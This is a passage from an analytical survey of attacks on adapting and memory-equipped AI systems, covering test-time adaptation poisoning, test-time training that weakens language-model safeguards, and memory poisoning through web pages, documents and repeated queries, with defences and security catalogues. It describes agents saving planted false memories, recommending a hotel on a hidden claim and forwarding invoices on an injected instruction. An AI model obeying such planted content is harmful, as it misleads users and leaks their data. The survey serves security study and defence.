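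Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such assumptions might exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows only the model's original weights, which are often public, and never sees other people's inputs. He can't improve an image by testing it repeatedly, since the model changes each time he sends one. Instead, he keeps a copy of the original model and adjusts it to match the answers he receives.

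Under these rules, the older attacks did much less harm. An adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 20% to 26%. Lack of access may not be the only reason. The original attack relied mainly on having poisoned inputs in the same batch as the victim's, but Su and colleagues placed the poisoned batches between those of ordinary users, so the damage had to persist in the model's weights.

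Su and colleagues' own attacks were stronger. One used images that leave the model undecided among the wrong answers, which produces large gradient steps. It raised TENT's error rate to 74%, compared with 44% for the same model without adaptation. But CoTTA, a more cautious method, stayed below 21% under every attack they tried on those images.

To find out why, they added precautions to simple entropy minimisation one at a time. The figures are error rates on ordinary users' images:

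| Precautions | Attack with confident wrong answers | Attack with undecided answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 74% |
| Ignore images on which the model is undecided | 46% | 36% |
| Also require the same answer for altered copies of an image | 24% | 20% |
| Also average the weights over many updates | 20% | 20% |
| Only restore random weights to their original values | 30% | 51% |

So the choice of adaptation method matters a lot. But the word "realistic" in the paper's subtitle fits the attacker's access better than his resources. He supplied half of the inputs and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, nearly ten times the change that Wu and colleagues considered almost imperceptible.

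Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, kept the limits on access but made the attack more selective. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify only images that carry a trigger, such as a patch in each corner. The trigger resembles the sticker that opened the car park barrier, but the attacker doesn't need to get any labeled photographs into the original training data. Instead, he sends altered images to the running service. When a batch contains both these images and a victim's image with the trigger, the model gives the victim's image the label he chose.

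On CIFAR-10-C, when the attacker supplied half the batch, the attack worked for 79% to 96% of triggered images, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. When the attacker's share varied from batch to batch but was mostly near 10%, the success rate averaged about 38%. The attack barely changed the overall mix of predicted labels, so an operator watching for a sudden excess of one label would probably miss it.

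The attack also got past several defences. Ignoring uncertain predictions didn't help, because the model was more certain about the attacker's images than about ordinary ones. Another defence, MedBN, bases normalisation on the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. In the road-sign example, the median would move only to about 0.07. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time, perhaps because an attacker who controls half the batch doesn't have to rely on a few extreme values. Averaging the weights reduced success to about 13%, but success rose back to 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped or flipped his images.

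These are all laboratory results on standard image collections. An attacker might be able to supply half the traffic to a small service at a quiet hour, but is unlikely to do so on one with thousands of active users. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes test-time adaptation in federated learning as an attractive way to fit a shared model to each participant's data, but one that also changes the attack surface.

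### Training data and test data in one batch

All of these attacks happen during deployment, since the developer finished training the model before release and the attacker only submits images to a running service. They are still causative, because the attacker's images change the rule that the service applies to other people's images.

Wu and colleagues explain that their attack differs from both evasion and conventional poisoning. The attacker leaves the victim's image alone, whereas in evasion he alters the image that the model gets wrong. He needs only unlabelled test inputs rather than access to the training data, which conventional poisoning requires. Cong and colleagues use the term "test-time poisoning", which implies that poisoning can happen outside training.

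A gradient step satisfies the narrow reading because the model minimises a loss over the batch, which makes the batch its training data for that step. Recomputing a mean and a standard deviation doesn't minimise any explicit loss, but it counts as learning if we also count SpamBayes, which only counted words, and the Berkeley group's simplest detector, which learned only a mean.

The causative game is harder to apply because its procedures A_T and A_E act on separate training and test data. In test-time adaptation, the same batch serves as both. The attacker chooses his images once, and he can't see the finished rule f beforehand because the model computes f from a batch that includes them.

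Wu and colleagues therefore had to solve a problem of this form:

choose M to minimise ℓ(f(x; θ(B ∪ M)), y).

M is the set of malicious images, B is the set of everyone else's images, x is the victim's image in B, and y is the wrong label. The settings θ depend on M, just as the rule f_c depended on the attacker's point x_c in the attack on support vector machines, so this attack is mathematically a form of poisoning.

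The Berkeley group's game for continually updated learners suits this case better because it has only one source of data. But in that game the system predicts on each example before learning from it, whereas an adapting model learns first, so each image helps determine the rule used to judge it.

So nobody can use the service without influencing it. Suppose a prankster puts tape on a road sign to see if the camera will misread it, and his photograph produces the only value of 8 in a batch of 200. The standard deviation rises to about 1.15, and another driver's value of 1 becomes 0.84. Classifying by capability would make every attack on the service causative, including this one, while classifying by intent would make the prank an exploratory attack with a side effect on other drivers.

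### How long must a change last to count as learning?

An attack can be causative even if its effect is brief, because the original definition sets no minimum duration. If a filter trains only on the last week's mail, a poisoned email may stop affecting it after a week. In test-time adaptation, the effect can last only a fraction of a second. A model that recomputes only its normalisation statistics discards them after each batch, so the attack doesn't affect a stop sign in the next batch.

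On the wide reading, an attack is causative only if it changes stored state that *later* inputs will meet. If the attacker's and victim's photographs arrive in the same batch, and the change lasts only for that batch, it affects no later input. The attack is then causative on the narrow reading but not on the wide one, although the wide reading is supposed to include more. The remedy is to count every input the altered rule is applied to, whether it arrives later or at the same time.

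With that correction, a short-lived change can be as causative as a permanent one. How long it lasts determines what the operator has to repair. After an attack on the statistics alone, the operator only has to correct some wrong answers. TENT and similar methods carry their updated weights into the next batch, so the operator may have to restore an earlier copy of the weights.

Some methods fall between these two. The random restoration that Su and colleagues tested returns each weight to its original value with a probability of 1% at every update. If an attack stops and later updates neither help nor hinder, half of the altered weights are restored after about 69 updates. Their version of weight averaging keeps 99.9% of the old average at each update and takes 0.1% from the current weights. A brief attack hardly moves the average, but any error that gets in takes about 693 updates to halve.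 An operator who relies on averaging should therefore not assume that the model will soon recover by itself.

Resetting the model after every batch would prevent any build-up, but the model would also lose what it had learned about the snow. Resetting would not protect the people who shared a batch with the attacker. They would need separate batches or a method that adapts to each image alone, though Wu and colleagues say such methods usually perform worse.

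### Language models that update while they run

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to language models. Some models take a few gradient steps on the request itself, or on a handful of related examples, before they answer, and then discard the changes. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that this can weaken the safeguards that earlier training built into the weights.

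In one set of tests, the models adapted only to a plainly worded harmful request. The average share of requests that produced a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts rose from 4% to 17%, although the two largest models changed little. Someone who only asks such a question is not trying to teach the model anything, so the attack is exploratory in intent, even though it changes the weights. If they also supply examples chosen to steer the update, the attack is causative, and these attacks were far more successful. In both cases, the changed weights are used only for that person's request.

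The change can also last for a whole conversation. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, built a chat service that adjusts a small set of extra weights after each user message and deletes them when the session ends. They sent it conversations designed to weaken its safeguards, then repeated the same user messages with the updates turned off. Across four models, the updates raised the attack's success rate by an average of 13 percentage points.

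Most of this increase disappeared when the model still answered the attacker's messages but learned from unrelated or harmless text, so the content it learned from mattered, not just the changes to its weights. The most effective safeguard was to check messages before the model learned from them. An existing filter flagged all 100 attack conversations before the final request. A detector that checked the updated model for signs of tampering missed every successful attack on the one model tested.

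Switching the updates off also separates the effect of changing the weights from the effect of earlier messages that the model can still read. The two can't be told apart in an ordinary chat log. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded 59% of the time without updates and 72% with them, so most of its success required only the earlier messages.

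## Is writing to an assistant's memory a causative attack?

If an attacker gets a false note saved in an assistant's memory, the assistant may give wrong answers weeks later without any further training. Whether the attack is causative depends on how literally one takes the 2006 definition's reference to training data.

### How a web page can change next month's answer

Suppose the hotel owner who invented a private beach stops rating chatbot replies and hides a sentence on his website instead: "The Seaview has a private beach." The sentence could reach a later conversation in five steps:

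1. A user asks her assistant to summarise the website, and it reads the hidden sentence.
2. The assistant writes the claim down as a memory entry.
3. The software stores the entry in a database outside the model.
4. A month later, she asks for a hotel by the sea. The software searches her entries and finds the one about the Seaview.
5. It gives the model this entry together with her question, and the model recommends the Seaview for its beach.

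The weights are the same at every step.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs for the second step. In one, the model selects what to save and calls a memory tool, as in ChatGPT. In the other, a separate program such as Mem0 reads the conversation and selects what to keep. For the fourth step, many systems compare the new question with each entry and pick those closest in meaning.

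Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the cycle as two formulas:

M_t = U(M_(t−1), τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_(t−1), x_t).

M_t is the memory after session t, and τ_t is the record of that session, including everything the assistant read. U is the procedure that writes to memory. When the user makes a new request x_t, the search ρ finds the relevant memory entries c_t. A website that the assistant reads in session 4 can therefore change M_4, which can in turn change the answer in session 5.

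The attack fails if any step fails. If the assistant saves the sentence 90% of the time, finds it for half of the relevant questions and acts on it in 80% of those cases, the hotel owner succeeds 36% of the time. A high rate of successful writes is therefore weak evidence of harm unless someone has also measured the later steps.

### The narrow and the wide reading

On the narrow reading, the hotel owner's attack is exploratory because he changed a database entry, not the rule that the model learned in training.

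The wide reading starts from a description of the whole system:

y_t = f(s_t, x_t)

s_(t+1) = U(s_t, x_t).

Here x_t is an input, y_t the output, and s_t the stored state when the input arrives. The first formula gives the output, and the second gives the stored state for the next input. An attack is causative if it changes s in a way that changes the output for a later input. The saved sentence does this, and so does a poisoned email in a filter that retrains, where s is the table of word counts. In a filter that doesn't retrain, the "timepiece" email changes its own y_t but not s.

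Counting any change to stored state that affects later responses as causative extends the 2006 definition and should not be presented as an interpretation of it. The Berkeley group classified forging intrusions to get an innocent machine blocked as an exploratory attack. Under the wide reading, that attack is causative, because the list of blocked machines is stored state and changing it alters the response to later traffic.

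Nobody seems to have proposed the wide reading under the name "causative", but several recent works come close. Yang and colleagues' formulas have almost the same form. *MemForm* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on how agents form memories, describes some of the attacker's material as experiences "presented for learning", though the model's parameters don't change. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) claims that memory turns a stateless tool into a "learning collaborator". This is partly a sales pitch, but it also treats saved notes as something learned.

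The original paper offers some support for counting a memory write as a causative attack. Barreno and colleagues allowed a hypothesis to be any representation of a function from inputs to outputs. Their extreme case was a lookup table that only stores the right answer for each training example. If such a table can be a hypothesis, then storing something can be a way of learning it. One could treat the model and its memory together as the hypothesis, so that every new memory entry changes it.

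Dong, Xu and colleagues, who attacked such a memory in 2025, took a different view. They argue that conventional backdoor attacks do not apply to memory records because, unlike training data, these records are used only as examples while the model answers. Both views are defensible because the definition of a causative attack dates from a time when the table of word counts and the learned rule were the same thing.

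The wide reading also needs a limit. Typing a stranger's password wrong five times may lock the stranger's account. That changes stored state and the response to a later login, but no learner is involved. To count as causative, an attack should at least alter state that a learned model uses to produce its output.

### Planting a memory by asking questions

AgentPoison (2024), an early attack on agents' memory, assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly and that later queries would contain the attacker's trigger phrase. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, considered these assumptions unrealistic. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user's ability to send questions and read answers.

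They do assume that all users share one memory. Each record holds a past question and the agent's reasoning about it. When a new question arrives, the agent looks up the most similar records and uses them as worked examples.

One of the agents tested answers questions about hospital records, and the attacker wants it to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. He asks ordinary questions about patient A and adds a false reason for looking up patient B. The agent repeats the substitution in its reasoning, which is then stored in memory. He keeps asking, including less of the false reason each time. The agent still makes the substitution because its own earlier reasoning is now among the examples it retrieves from memory. In the end, memory contains ordinary questions paired with the wrong reasoning.

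Dong and colleagues tested three agents on four datasets: two of hospital records, one of online shopping and one of exam questions. For each combination they chose nine pairs of a victim and a substitute. In most tests the attacker sent 15 questions, mixed in with 50 from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions put the intended reasoning into memory, and the agent repeated that false reasoning on 76.8% of later test questions about the victim. The second figure ranged from 57% on one hospital dataset to 99% for one version of the shopping agent. Answers to other questions hardly got worse, except on the exam, where performance fell by 10 percentage points.

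The other users' questions never mentioned the victim, which made the attack easier. In a hospital that had already treated patient A, the memory might contain correct records about him that would compete with the attacker's.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this with another hospital agent. They gave it six correct records before the attack, two of them about the victim. The table shows how often the agent then used the wrong patient's data:

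| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

A handful of correct records in memory was enough to stop most attacks when the agent retrieved only three records. When it retrieved ten, the attacker's records were more likely to be among them. For Llama, the wrong reasoning still entered memory nearly every time, but the agent rarely followed it. Researchers who measured only writing to memory would therefore have counted this attack as a success.

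Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. That doesn't quite follow, because the attacker's records compete mainly with records that resemble the question, and a patient who arrived this morning may have none. In earlier tests by Dong and colleagues, increasing the number of unrelated questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success from 69% to 31% on one hospital dataset but made little difference on the other or in the shop.

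The follow-up also tested a weaker attack, with a single pair of patients and two to four questions from the attacker instead of 15. The number of trials is also unclear. Sunil and colleagues prepared 50 versions of the attack, but the 7% is rounded from 6.67%, which 50 trials cannot produce. The drop is too large to dismiss on these grounds, though the percentages may not transfer to other systems.

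### Planting a memory through a document

The hotel owner never talks to the user's assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues put their attacker in the same position. He controls a document that the victim asks the assistant to read, but has no access to the memory, the model or any later conversation.

The study used 700 test cases built from 15 kinds of document, including news articles, legal filings and code. Each case paired a document with a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. A write to memory counted as a success only if the saved entry had the intended meaning. One language model wrote the hidden text and another criticised it, over repeated rounds, until they produced a template that worked across many documents.

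GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases, and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, saving it in only 15 of the 200 cases meant to influence its actions. The models differ too much for a single success rate to describe AI assistants in general.

For the later steps, Pulipaka and colleagues opened new conversations without the document. Their paper is inconsistent about what its 60–89% range measures. The abstract gives it as the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's intended action, while the introduction gives it as how often the assistant retrieved the memories at all. The end-to-end figures are clearer. With a separate memory program, every step succeeded in 41% to 74% of the tests of conversational behaviour, and in up to 66% of the tests in which an agent had a task close to the attacker's goal.

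Some earlier results depended on simpler memory systems. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises the Zombie Agents attack because it needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. Any system that removes duplicates would have stopped it.

Yang and colleagues tested how long one planted entry keeps working over long series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, a workplace chat service. They added false text to one result that the agent received from a tool, and did not intervene again. They ran the same tests on five memory systems. In 31 of the 155 series, the memory already held about 48 earlier conversations on average.

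In their example, an email falsely claims that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every invoice from then on. It may also record each time it forwards one, and these records can mislead it later even if someone deletes the original entry. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and distinguish it from the persistence of the original entry.

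They measure both whether an attack ever works and how often it works. Suppose they run ten series, each with 20 tasks after the false email, and the agent forwards one invoice in five of the series. The attack succeeded in half of the series but in only 5 of 200 tasks, so a headline could truthfully report either 50% or 2.5%.

All five systems were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Tailoring the false text to a particular memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) offers a general reason for the differences: an agent that readily saves and retrieves information does better on long tasks but also gives an attacker more chances.

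### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented commercial case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a community that maintains lists of security risks, describes a flaw that researchers at Cisco found. A developer copies a software project that an attacker has prepared. Claude Code detects missing packages and offers to install them, and the developer agrees. The attacker's text then reaches the assistant's memory and global settings, where it can affect other projects and survives a restart of the computer.

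The flaw was serious because Claude Code placed user memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions to which a model tends to give the most weight. After Cisco reported the flaw, version 2.1.50 stopped putting memories there. The article is hardly an independent account, since its author works at Cisco and helps lead OWASP's work on this kind of risk. It describes what the researchers could do, not an attack on real victims.

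The case also isn't purely an attack on a learner. If code in the installed package edited the memory file directly, as the account suggests, that part was an intrusion in the Berkeley group's sense. The attacker broke into the developer's computer, and the assistant's memory was one of the files he changed.

Ordinary companies have tried something milder. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports on web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In links seen in email over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in fields such as finance and health, and one sold security products.

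These counts cover only attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether anyone received a biased recommendation as a result. It acknowledged that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The attempts do show that companies consider a place in an assistant's memory worth having, and some of them used free tools made for this purpose.

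### What do security catalogues call it?

OWASP (2025) lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" sixth among the ten main risks for AI agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a vendor's summary, includes retrieval collections, memory and context windows in this category. A context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including earlier messages in a chat.

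ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, divides "AI Agent Context Poisoning" into two techniques. In the first, *Memory*, an attacker manipulates a model's memory to "persist changes to the LLM to future chat sessions". This wording is imprecise because the language model itself does not change. In the second, *Thread*, an attacker plants instructions in a chat thread, where they last as long as the thread does.

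Microsoft used the ATLAS labels for the "Summarize with AI" buttons. It classified the filled-in request as prompt injection and, separately, the saved memory entry as a way for the attacker to keep their influence.

Neither catalogue addresses whether the system has learned anything. Both use "poisoning" for text that never enters a training set, and both put memory and the context window under one heading. In the NIST report's scheme, all of this would fall under the deployment stage.

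### One sentence in four places

The hotel owner's sentence shows what each label leaves out. Assume that the assistant reads it on his website in every case.

In the first variant, the assistant has no memory. The user asks for a summary and, two messages later, for a hotel with a beach. The assistant recommends the Seaview because the sentence is still in the chat. When she opens a new chat, the sentence is no longer in the assistant's context.

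In the second, the assistant saves the sentence to her own memory. She may hear about the beach for months, but nobody else does.

In the third, she works at a travel agency where the whole staff shares one assistant and its memory. When she asks for a summary, the sentence goes into the shared memory, and the assistant may then recommend the beach to her colleagues' customers, though those colleagues have never seen the website.

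In the fourth case, the developer logs the chat and later trains a new model on it. That model may then repeat the claim to people anywhere.

| Where the sentence ends up | Who may get a false answer | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single chat | The same user, until the chat ends | Exploratory | Disputed |
| One user's memory | The same user, in later chats | Exploratory | Causative |
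| A shared memory | Everyone who uses the store | Exploratory | Causative |
| A log used for training | Users of the new model | Causative | Causative |

The narrow reading, like the division into training and deployment, draws the line between the shared memory and the training log. Both therefore put a sentence in shared memory that misleads a whole travel agency in the same class as a sentence in a single chat that disappears when the user closes the window. The wide reading separates the two, as long as it doesn't count the single chat as causative.

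The last row assumes that the hotel owner hoped to influence training. If he didn't, the training was a side effect, as with the schoolboy's doctor's note.

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Dong and colleagues assume that users share a memory, and they cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone", which they take to mean that users share their saved memories. But that setting seems to be about training, so it belongs to the fourth variant and would not make one user's note appear in another user's chat the next day.

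### If memory counts, why not the context window?

Chat software usually sends the model all the earlier messages along with each new one. If x_t is a single message, the earlier messages are stored state. The hidden sentence is then part of s when the user asks about beaches, and it changes the answer. By the formula, the attack in the single chat is causative, and so is almost every prompt injection, as long as the user sends another message after it.

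One solution is to treat a whole conversation as a single input. Yang and colleagues' notation does this, since in it, memory changes only when a session ends. The hidden sentence and the question about beaches then belong to the same x, and s has not changed. But the formula works equally well with either unit, so the choice of unit needs a reason.

A more radical response would be to accept the conclusion because models do learn from the text they are given. If a prompt contains a few sums and their answers in an unfamiliar notation, a language model can often work out the notation and solve the next sum. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some have argued that it resembles training by gradient descent. If it literally were such training, a planted sentence would be training data, and the attack might be causative even on the narrow reading.

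Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and they rely on an operation called attention, which combines earlier parts of the text according to how well they match the current part. Suppose a prompt gives two examples, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and then asks about 3. A learner with the rule y = wx could start at w = 0 and take one gradient step on the squared error (halved, for convenience). With a learning rate of 0.2, that gives

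w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

so it answers 6. A simplified form of attention can skip the weight w. It multiplies each example's answer by the match between the example and the question, and adds up the results:

0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6.

The two calculations are the same sum in a different order. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one such attention layer can perform a gradient step on problems of this kind. They also trained small networks on these problems and found that the networks behaved much like gradient descent.

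Shen, Mishra and Khashabi replied in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2024) that this is weak evidence about real language models. The small networks had trained specifically on regression problems, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. They also noted that the order of the examples makes no difference in the sum above but often changes a real language model's answer. When they compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, the results did not match.

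Later work has not settled the matter. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2024) found that untrained networks, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt, scored about as well as trained ones on some measures of similarity to gradient descent. This undermines part of the earlier evidence. But *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that a prompt's effect on one transformer block is mathematically equivalent to a small change in that block's weights.

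The equivalence between a prompt and a weight change is exact, but it doesn't prove much about learning. For example, if a block multiplies its input by a weight of 2, an input of 3 gives an output of 6 without the prompt. If the prompt raises the input to 4, the output is 8, which a weight of about 2.67 would also have produced from the original 3. For the next word, the prompt might raise an input of 5 to 6, and the equivalent weight would be 2.4. Each word needs a different equivalent weight, and the network doesn't store any of them.

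Resolving the dispute over whether reading a prompt counts as learning wouldn't separate memory from chat. The software retrieves a memory entry and puts it in the prompt, so the entry reaches the model through the context window, as a chat message does. The model processes "The Seaview has a private beach" the same way whether the sentence arrived five minutes ago or came out of a database, so reading it counts as learning in both cases or in neither. Any difference must lie in what the surrounding software does with the sentence.

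### Must the change outlast the session or reach other people?

A defender of the wide reading could therefore add the condition that an attack is causative only if its effect outlasts the session or reaches someone else. This gives the expected answers for the hotel owner. The sentence in the single chat does neither, so it is not causative. The sentence in one user's memory outlasts the session, and the sentence in shared memory also reaches someone else.

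Some chats also meet this condition, so it is less clear-cut than it seems. MITRE notes that a thread may continue over several sessions, and that larger context windows let planted instructions last longer. In a shared thread, such as a Slack channel with an AI agent, one person's message can change how the agent responds to everyone else. A user who keeps the same chat open for a year is in much the same position as one who starts a new chat every day with memory switched on.

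Some attacks that clearly change a learned rule don't meet the condition. An attack on the chat service that Feng and colleagues built worked by training the model, but its effect neither outlasted the session nor reached anyone else. It is causative on the narrow reading, but a wide reading with this condition would exclude it. Wu and colleagues' attack on test-time adaptation meets the condition only because the attacker's images shared a batch with other people's.

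So duration and reach can't define learning, but they help decide what to treat as one input. A sensible unit is one person's conversation. A planted sentence affects the rest of that conversation as part of the input, but it affects the same person's next conversation, or a colleague in the same channel, through state the system has kept. With this unit, the private chat is exploratory, and both kinds of memory and the shared channel are causative. The year-long chat remains exploratory, which is awkward, but the user can end the effect by closing the chat.

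An attack on Feng and colleagues' service still counts as causative only under the narrow reading, because the altered weights are never used in a second conversation. To cover all these cases with a single label, one would have to call an attack causative if it satisfies either reading, and specify which.

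## Which classification tells a defender more, and what does each miss?

A label can fit its definition and still be no use to the person dealing with the attack. Four practical questions help to compare the two schemes:

1. Can a defender assign the label when the attack comes to light?
2. Do attacks that work the same way get the same label?
3. Does the label suggest a defence?
4. Does it show what needs repair?

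The table applies both schemes to ten cases, two of them new. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model to work out its parameters or build a copy. A tampered checkpoint is a saved model whose weights someone altered before the victim downloaded it. The stage column follows the NIST report where the report covers the case.

| Case | Influence, narrow reading | Influence, wide reading | Stage | What needs repair |
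|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Timepiece" email to a fixed filter | Exploratory | Exploratory | Deployment | Nothing in the filter |
| Dictionary emails to a filter that retrains | Causative | Causative | Training | Training data and word scores |
| Hotel owner's ratings, used in training | Causative | Causative | Training | Training data and the new model |
| Malicious images in a shared batch | Causative | Causative | Deployment | Wrong answers, and any weights carried over |
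| False sentence in a private chat | Exploratory | Exploratory | Deployment | Nothing once the chat is closed |
| False note in an assistant's memory | Exploratory | Causative | Deployment | The note and anything derived from it |
| Hidden instruction to pay a false invoice | Exploratory | Exploratory | Deployment | The payment |
| Model extraction | Exploratory | Exploratory | Deployment | Nothing in the model, but the attacker keeps his copy |
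| Clinic A's snooping in federated learning | Exploratory | Exploratory | Training | Nothing in the model, but Clinic A keeps the patient's record |
| Tampered checkpoint | Neither | Causative | Training | The weights |

### Labelling an attack when it appears

An operator can tell from the date alone whether an attack came before or after release. But if a system retrains in service, as the target of the Boiling Frog attack does, the operator has to work out whether it will learn from the attacker's input before labeling the attack causative or exploratory.

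An operator can do much of the classification in advance by listing every channel that feeds the training data, the weights or the memory. Anything suspicious that arrives through one of these channels might be causative, even if nobody knows what the sender wanted.

Often the first sign of an attack is a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant recommends the Seaview hotel for a private beach it doesn't have. The claim could come from the current chat, a saved note or the weights. The operator can ask again in a new chat with memory and web search switched off. If the assistant still mentions the beach, the claim is probably in the weights. If it mentions the beach only when memory is on, the likely source is a saved note. Answers vary, so the operator should repeat the question a few times. These tests can locate the state the attacker changed, even if no one knows when the attack happened.

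The method fails for a backdoor that nobody has triggered, because the answers are still correct. Neither scheme helps with that.

### Grouping like with like

Malicious images in a batch and dictionary emails both change the rule that a system applies to other people's inputs, so the influence axis groups them together. Dividing attacks by stage instead groups the images with the "timepiece" email, which doesn't change any rule.

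Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack during training, but their three real cases fit that definition only if "training" includes any learning after release. The cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. In all three, they write, the attackers acted after the first release and counted on the model continuing to update. For Tay, this depends on their statement that it updated in real time from its conversations.

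The narrow reading of influence works less well for memory. It puts a saved false note in a different class from a false entry in a filter's word counts, although both are stored data that distort later answers.

### Keeping an attacker guessing

Barreno and colleagues organised their 2010 survey of defences by the influence axis. An exploratory attacker can't change the filter, so the defender tries to keep him from learning how it works, for instance by keeping the training data secret. The defender can also use features that are hard to disguise. A filter that matches strings inexactly may still recognise "watch" when it is spelled "w4tch".

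The attacker can also learn by testing. Lowd and Meek studied filters that add up a score for each feature of a message. They showed that an attacker who has one message that gets through and one that doesn't can find, in a manageable number of tests, the smallest change that gets his message through. He turns one message into the other a word at a time and finds the filter's boundary where the verdict changes.

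Limiting feedback makes this harder. Mail operators suppress bounce messages and block remote images, which can tell a sender that someone has opened his email. Barreno and colleagues also suggest that some defenders could send false feedback.

Another option is to randomise the filter's decisions. If the filter always gave the same answer, a spammer could test each wording once. If it instead lets one wording through 30% of the time and another 50%, he needs about 90 tests of each to tell them apart reliably. But a randomised filter also makes random mistakes with ordinary mail, and Barreno and colleagues expected randomisation to suit only a few systems.

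Model extraction shows how little a limit on queries may achieve. A website estimates monthly rents with a secret formula that gives fixed amounts for each square metre and each bedroom, plus a base amount. It estimates 900 for a 50 m² flat with one bedroom, 1,000 for a 60 m² flat with one bedroom, and 1,000 for a 50 m² flat with two. A rival can now calculate the whole formula:

rent = 300 + 10 × area + 100 × bedrooms.

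Three questions were enough, so a limit of ten a day would not have protected it.

Large neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even building an equivalent model takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Attackers can still learn useful details, as Carlini and colleagues showed when they used queries to work out the internal dimensions of commercial language models and, up to some mathematical symmetries, one of their layers. Vassilev and colleagues mention query limits and the detection of suspicious queries as defences, but warn that a determined attacker can get around them.

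Defences against probing do little to stop a prompt injection hidden on a hotel's website, which may work without prior testing. For prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest assuming that the model will sometimes produce malicious output and designing the system to limit what that output can do. The exploratory label is therefore useful for choosing a defence against probing, but it also covers many attacks that involve no probing.

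### Testing each message before training

Barreno and colleagues recommend defending against causative attacks by either removing bad data before training or using a learner that a little bad data can't change much. The second approach comes from robust statistics. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have an average and a median of 3. If an attacker replaces the 5 with 5,000, the average rises to 1,002 but the median is still 3. An attacker can move an average any distance by changing one value, but has to change about half the values to do that to a median. Statisticians call that required share the breakdown point.

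For removing bad data, the group devised Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. (The NIST report expands the initials as "Region of Non-Interest".) It tests each new message in four steps:

1. Train a filter on a sample of existing mail.
2. Train a second filter on the same sample plus the new message.
3. Test both filters on a quiz set of messages with known labels.
4. Reject the new message if the second filter does substantially worse.

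To decide what counts as substantial, Barreno and colleagues measured the effect of 50 messages from the existing inbox in the same way. They rejected a new message if its effect was more than three standard deviations below the median effect of those 50.

In an invented example, the first filter recognises 46 of 50 legitimate quiz messages. Ordinary messages change this score by a median of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so RONI rejects any message that lowers it by more than 3. A dictionary email lowers the score to 30, so RONI rejects it. A focused email, written to block a competitor's bid, leaves the score at 46 because the quiz set contains nothing like the bid, so RONI accepts it.

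The experimental results were similar. RONI caught every dictionary email, and the effect of each was more than five standard deviations from the median. It caught only 7% of focused emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. Even with RONI, the filter classified just 21% of the target messages as legitimate when all the words had been guessed.

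RONI also rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. After this screening, the filter correctly labeled 95% of ham, down from 97%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. Apparently, training on some ordinary messages makes a filter less accurate. Training with RONI took about a hundred times as long, in unoptimised code. Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI might reject correctly labeled examples of a new kind of spam because they look unlike the old kind.

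Knowing that an attack is causative helps a defender choose a suitable type of defence, but the choice also depends on whether the attack is targeted. Vassilev and colleagues similarly write that poisoning which ruins a whole model usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy, while targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

### Do impact tests work for memories?

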